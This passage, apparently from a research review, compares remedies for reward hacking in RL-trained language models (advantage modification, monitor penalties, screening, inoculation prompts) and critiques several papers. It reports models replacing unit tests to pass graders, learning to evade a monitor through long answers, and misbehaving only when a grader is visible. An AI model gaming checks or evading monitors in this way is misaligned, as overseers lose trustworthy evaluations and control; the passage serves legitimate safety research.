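The table shows how differently these behave when all hacks have the same score and all other answers share a lower one. It gives the modified reward for a hack that originally earned 3.5. An honest answer that compiles but fails the tests keeps its reward of 0.5.

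| Hacks in a group of eight | Subtraction, $\alpha=2$ | Multiplication, $\alpha=1$ | Multiplication, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −2.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

As hacks become common, they stand out less from the group and $z$ shrinks. A hack then still gets a higher reward than an honest failure under subtraction or under multiplication with a strength of 1. Multiplication with a strength of 2 makes the reward negative whenever $z$ is above zero. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, which hacked 84.0% of the time with multiplication at a strength of 1, 64.8% with subtraction at a strength of 2, and 24.9% with multiplication at a strength of 2.

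In the last row, the method has no effect because all the answers have the same score. Real scores would differ slightly between hacks, so the update would favour the hacks that looked least like shortcuts.

The main results are below. For the share of problems solved, the models had no access to the tests.

| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama: hacks | Llama: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
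| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Block the direction while generating answers | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplication | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Trained without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Multiplication did best, but the AI judge came fairly close when given a general question about whether the answer exploited the evaluator. The comparison doesn't include the spread across seeds, so we can't tell how reliable the difference of seven to nine percentage points is.

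The method description also probably contains an error. As described, the method takes the score from the last token of the *prompt*, which is the same for every answer in a group. Every $z$ would then be zero, so the reported results make sense only if the score came from the answers.

Advantage Modification changes the reward before GRPO calculates the advantages, so it is not a new update rule, despite its name. The change uses information about what a shortcut looks like, which the tests do not provide.

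### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompts

*Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) used a similar loophole to compare remedies on another small model, Qwen3-4B. The prompt included the test function's name but did not mention that an answer could replace the function. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. In every run without a remedy, the model learned the hack within about 80 to 100 updates, and the trained models hacked in 79% of test answers. In another 14%, they solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

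The benchmark tested two ways to use a monitor that flags hacks. A *penalty* subtracts as much reward from a flagged answer as a correct solution earns. *Screening* removes flagged answers from the update. Each combination had three training runs.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Some hacking remained under screening even though no full hack ever entered an update. Correct answers that also replaced the tests still earned reward, so replacing the tests kept becoming more common.

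Imperfect monitors gave much less predictable results. Most runs either avoided hacking completely or ended up hacking 40% to 60% of the time. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the penalty runs averaged 15% hacking because one of the three learned to hack. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, was right only 80% of the time during training, yet none of its three penalty runs hacked. Someone who trained only one run per monitor could easily have ranked the two monitors incorrectly.

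Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, missed hacks and false alarms. An AI judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks, and its penalty still gave some protection. It also wrongly flagged many legitimate answers, so the models learned less about programming. When the benchmark used the same judge for screening, the models hacked in two of three runs.

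In one failed run, screening removed over half of the answers. Correct answers were rare, so the hacks it missed made up most of what the model learned from. Penalties can fail if they are too small. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, a hack still earns 10% of that reward on average, which is more than a wrong answer earns. Most penalty runs stayed free of hacking anyway, so this margin alone doesn't determine the outcome.

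GRPO can also teach a model to evade the monitor. If all eight answers hack and the monitor flags seven, the hack it missed gets an advantage of 2.65. If the monitor misses hacks at random, the model learns nothing from this, but if it tends to miss hacks in long answers, the update makes long answers more likely. In one run, the answers grew much longer than in other runs, and hacks got past the judge, which was less accurate on long answers. Monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the runs that hacked, though there were too few such runs to establish the cause.

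Both methods depend on the monitor for information about the shortcut. Screening looks more like a changed update rule because it doesn't alter the rewards, but it still needs the monitor to identify which answers to remove.

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the training prompts but not the update rule. The designer adds an instruction that asks for or permits hacking during training, then removes it afterwards, hoping that the model has learned to hack only when asked. In *Steering RL Training*, some models trained this way rarely hacked without the instruction, while others hacked almost all the time. The most protective prompt explained the loophole in full, and it also reduced programming performance the most.

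Hacking can also depend on context without such a prompt. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic described a version of Claude that they had trained on the most exploitable environments they could find. It hacked graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. When the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was visible, however, it misbehaved on those tests too. Checking whether later training has removed a hack therefore requires tests that resemble the original graded tasks.

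### Gridworlds in text form

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models saw the grid and the available moves but no description of the goal. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't correct hacking and that the main cause is a failure to explore. Their three most informative grids support different explanations.

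In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one arrow tile, which earned a reward of about 22 but a hidden progress score of about 0. Çağatan and Zhao call sailing laps the best policy and say that the models never sampled it. But sampling laps might not have changed the outcome, because the two behaviours earn nearly the same reward, as in the original grid. A much larger model that sailed laps without any training on the task earned a reward of only 24.1, with a hidden score of 48.4.

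In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more reward than the safe path whenever the supervisor is away. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes:

- They replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which also compares individual moves made from the same grid position. This is a real change to the update rule, and it made no difference.
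- They told the model to consider unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. It explored more at first, then found the shortcut and settled on it.
- They let the model see its last ten moves instead of two, with no effect.
- They added an entropy bonus. A weight of 0.01 changed nothing, and a weight of 0.1 made the model write incoherent text.

These results are what the theory predicts for a reward-preferred shortcut.

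The third grid, Island Navigation, is a fairer test of update rules because its reward matches the intended goal. Reaching the goal earns about 45 points, but the smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, which ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1 point, so drowning quickly scores higher than wandering around without finding the goal. Drowning still scores lower than reaching the goal, but GiGPO and the entropy bonus didn't fix this behavior either.

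Each group had only four attempts. If none reaches the goal, GRPO gives the highest advantage to the attempt that loses the fewest points, typically the one that drowns first. GiGPO can compare individual moves more precisely, but it can't reward a route that no attempt has taken. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs at that size didn't reliably do so.

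### Copying a search query

In *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), changing the prompt got a model past an inferior shortcut, which was to copy a search query instead of rewriting it. The model, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO to rewrite queries. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how well the search engine ranked its top ten results. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the original queries scored 0.663 and the untrained model's rewrites averaged 0.637, so copying the query scored higher than a typical rewrite. But the best trained model reached 0.696, which was better than copying.

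The researchers varied the prompt and added a small penalty for copying:

| Set-up | Search score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows the model to keep the query | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt produced almost all of the improvement, although the paper emphasises the need for an explicit penalty. The prompt changed which answers the model sampled, so GRPO had better rewrites to reinforce. The penalty puts direct information about the shortcut into the reward. It may also have forced changes to queries that were already ideal, though a difference of 0.002 is too small to establish this. The update rule was the same in all three set-ups.

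### Conservative training before the on-policy phase

A model's earlier training also affects what it samples. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that cautious offline training, which uses stored answers, makes later hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a setting $\beta$ that controls how close the model stays to its original behaviour. They then trained it online on school mathematics problems, with three learned reward models as the proxy and the share of correct answers as the true reward.

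The damage measure adds up the periods when the proxy had grown more than the true reward, relative to their starting values. It rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as $\beta$ rose from 0.31 to 1.00 to 2.38. This is weak evidence that a higher $\beta$ increases damage, because only one run is reported for each setting, and three results would fall in increasing order one time in six even if $\beta$ had no effect. For most of training, the true reward had also grown more than the proxy, which is the opposite of hacking, and the damage measure excludes those periods.

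The comparison is also flawed because Sahoo and colleagues used the same $\beta$ to set the strength of a penalty in the online phase, so the runs differed in both phases. They attribute the result to cautious training, which they say reduces the variety of answers and leaves the model with fewer ways to improve. However, the three models had nearly identical entropy before the online phase, and the most cautious one gained entropy during it. The proof in the paper's appendix also shows entropy rising with $\beta$, the opposite of the stated claim. The hypothesis that a cautious starting policy can backfire remains untested, and it concerns the starting point and the objective more than the update rule.

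### What may not transfer to robots and games

Pretrained language models may be able to use a shortcut before reinforcement learning begins. Both of Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests in the first update. The rate in *Steering RL Training* was much lower, at 0.09%, but even at that rate a batch of 256 answers contains an attempt about once every four or five updates. A robot that starts with random movements is far less likely to complete a cartwheel by chance. A small step size or a short training run would therefore give a language model less protection against rare shortcuts.

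A pretrained model can also serve as a reference policy that rarely hacks, which a robot trained from scratch lacks. These experiments provide little evidence about how well a KL penalty toward that reference would work at a useful strength. Wu and Tang gave their penalty a weight of 0.001. By the formula derived earlier, a reward gap of 3 would then multiply the odds of hacking by $e^{3000}$, so the penalty hardly restrains the policy that training moves toward.

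The programming tasks also give the model one score for a whole answer, much as in a bandit problem, whereas a walking robot usually receives a reward at every step. Results about comparing complete answers may not hold when the learner has to work out which of many movements earned the reward.

Finally, several remedies rely on the model's understanding of language. Wu and Tang used sentences about support tickets to find a direction that also picked out rewritten tests, presumably because the model had already learned a general idea of a shortcut from text. Inoculation prompting needs a model that can follow instructions. A control network that has received only joint angles and contact forces has no such concept to measure and can't read a prompt, so its designer would need examples of the particular hack or a direct measurement of the robot's behaviour.
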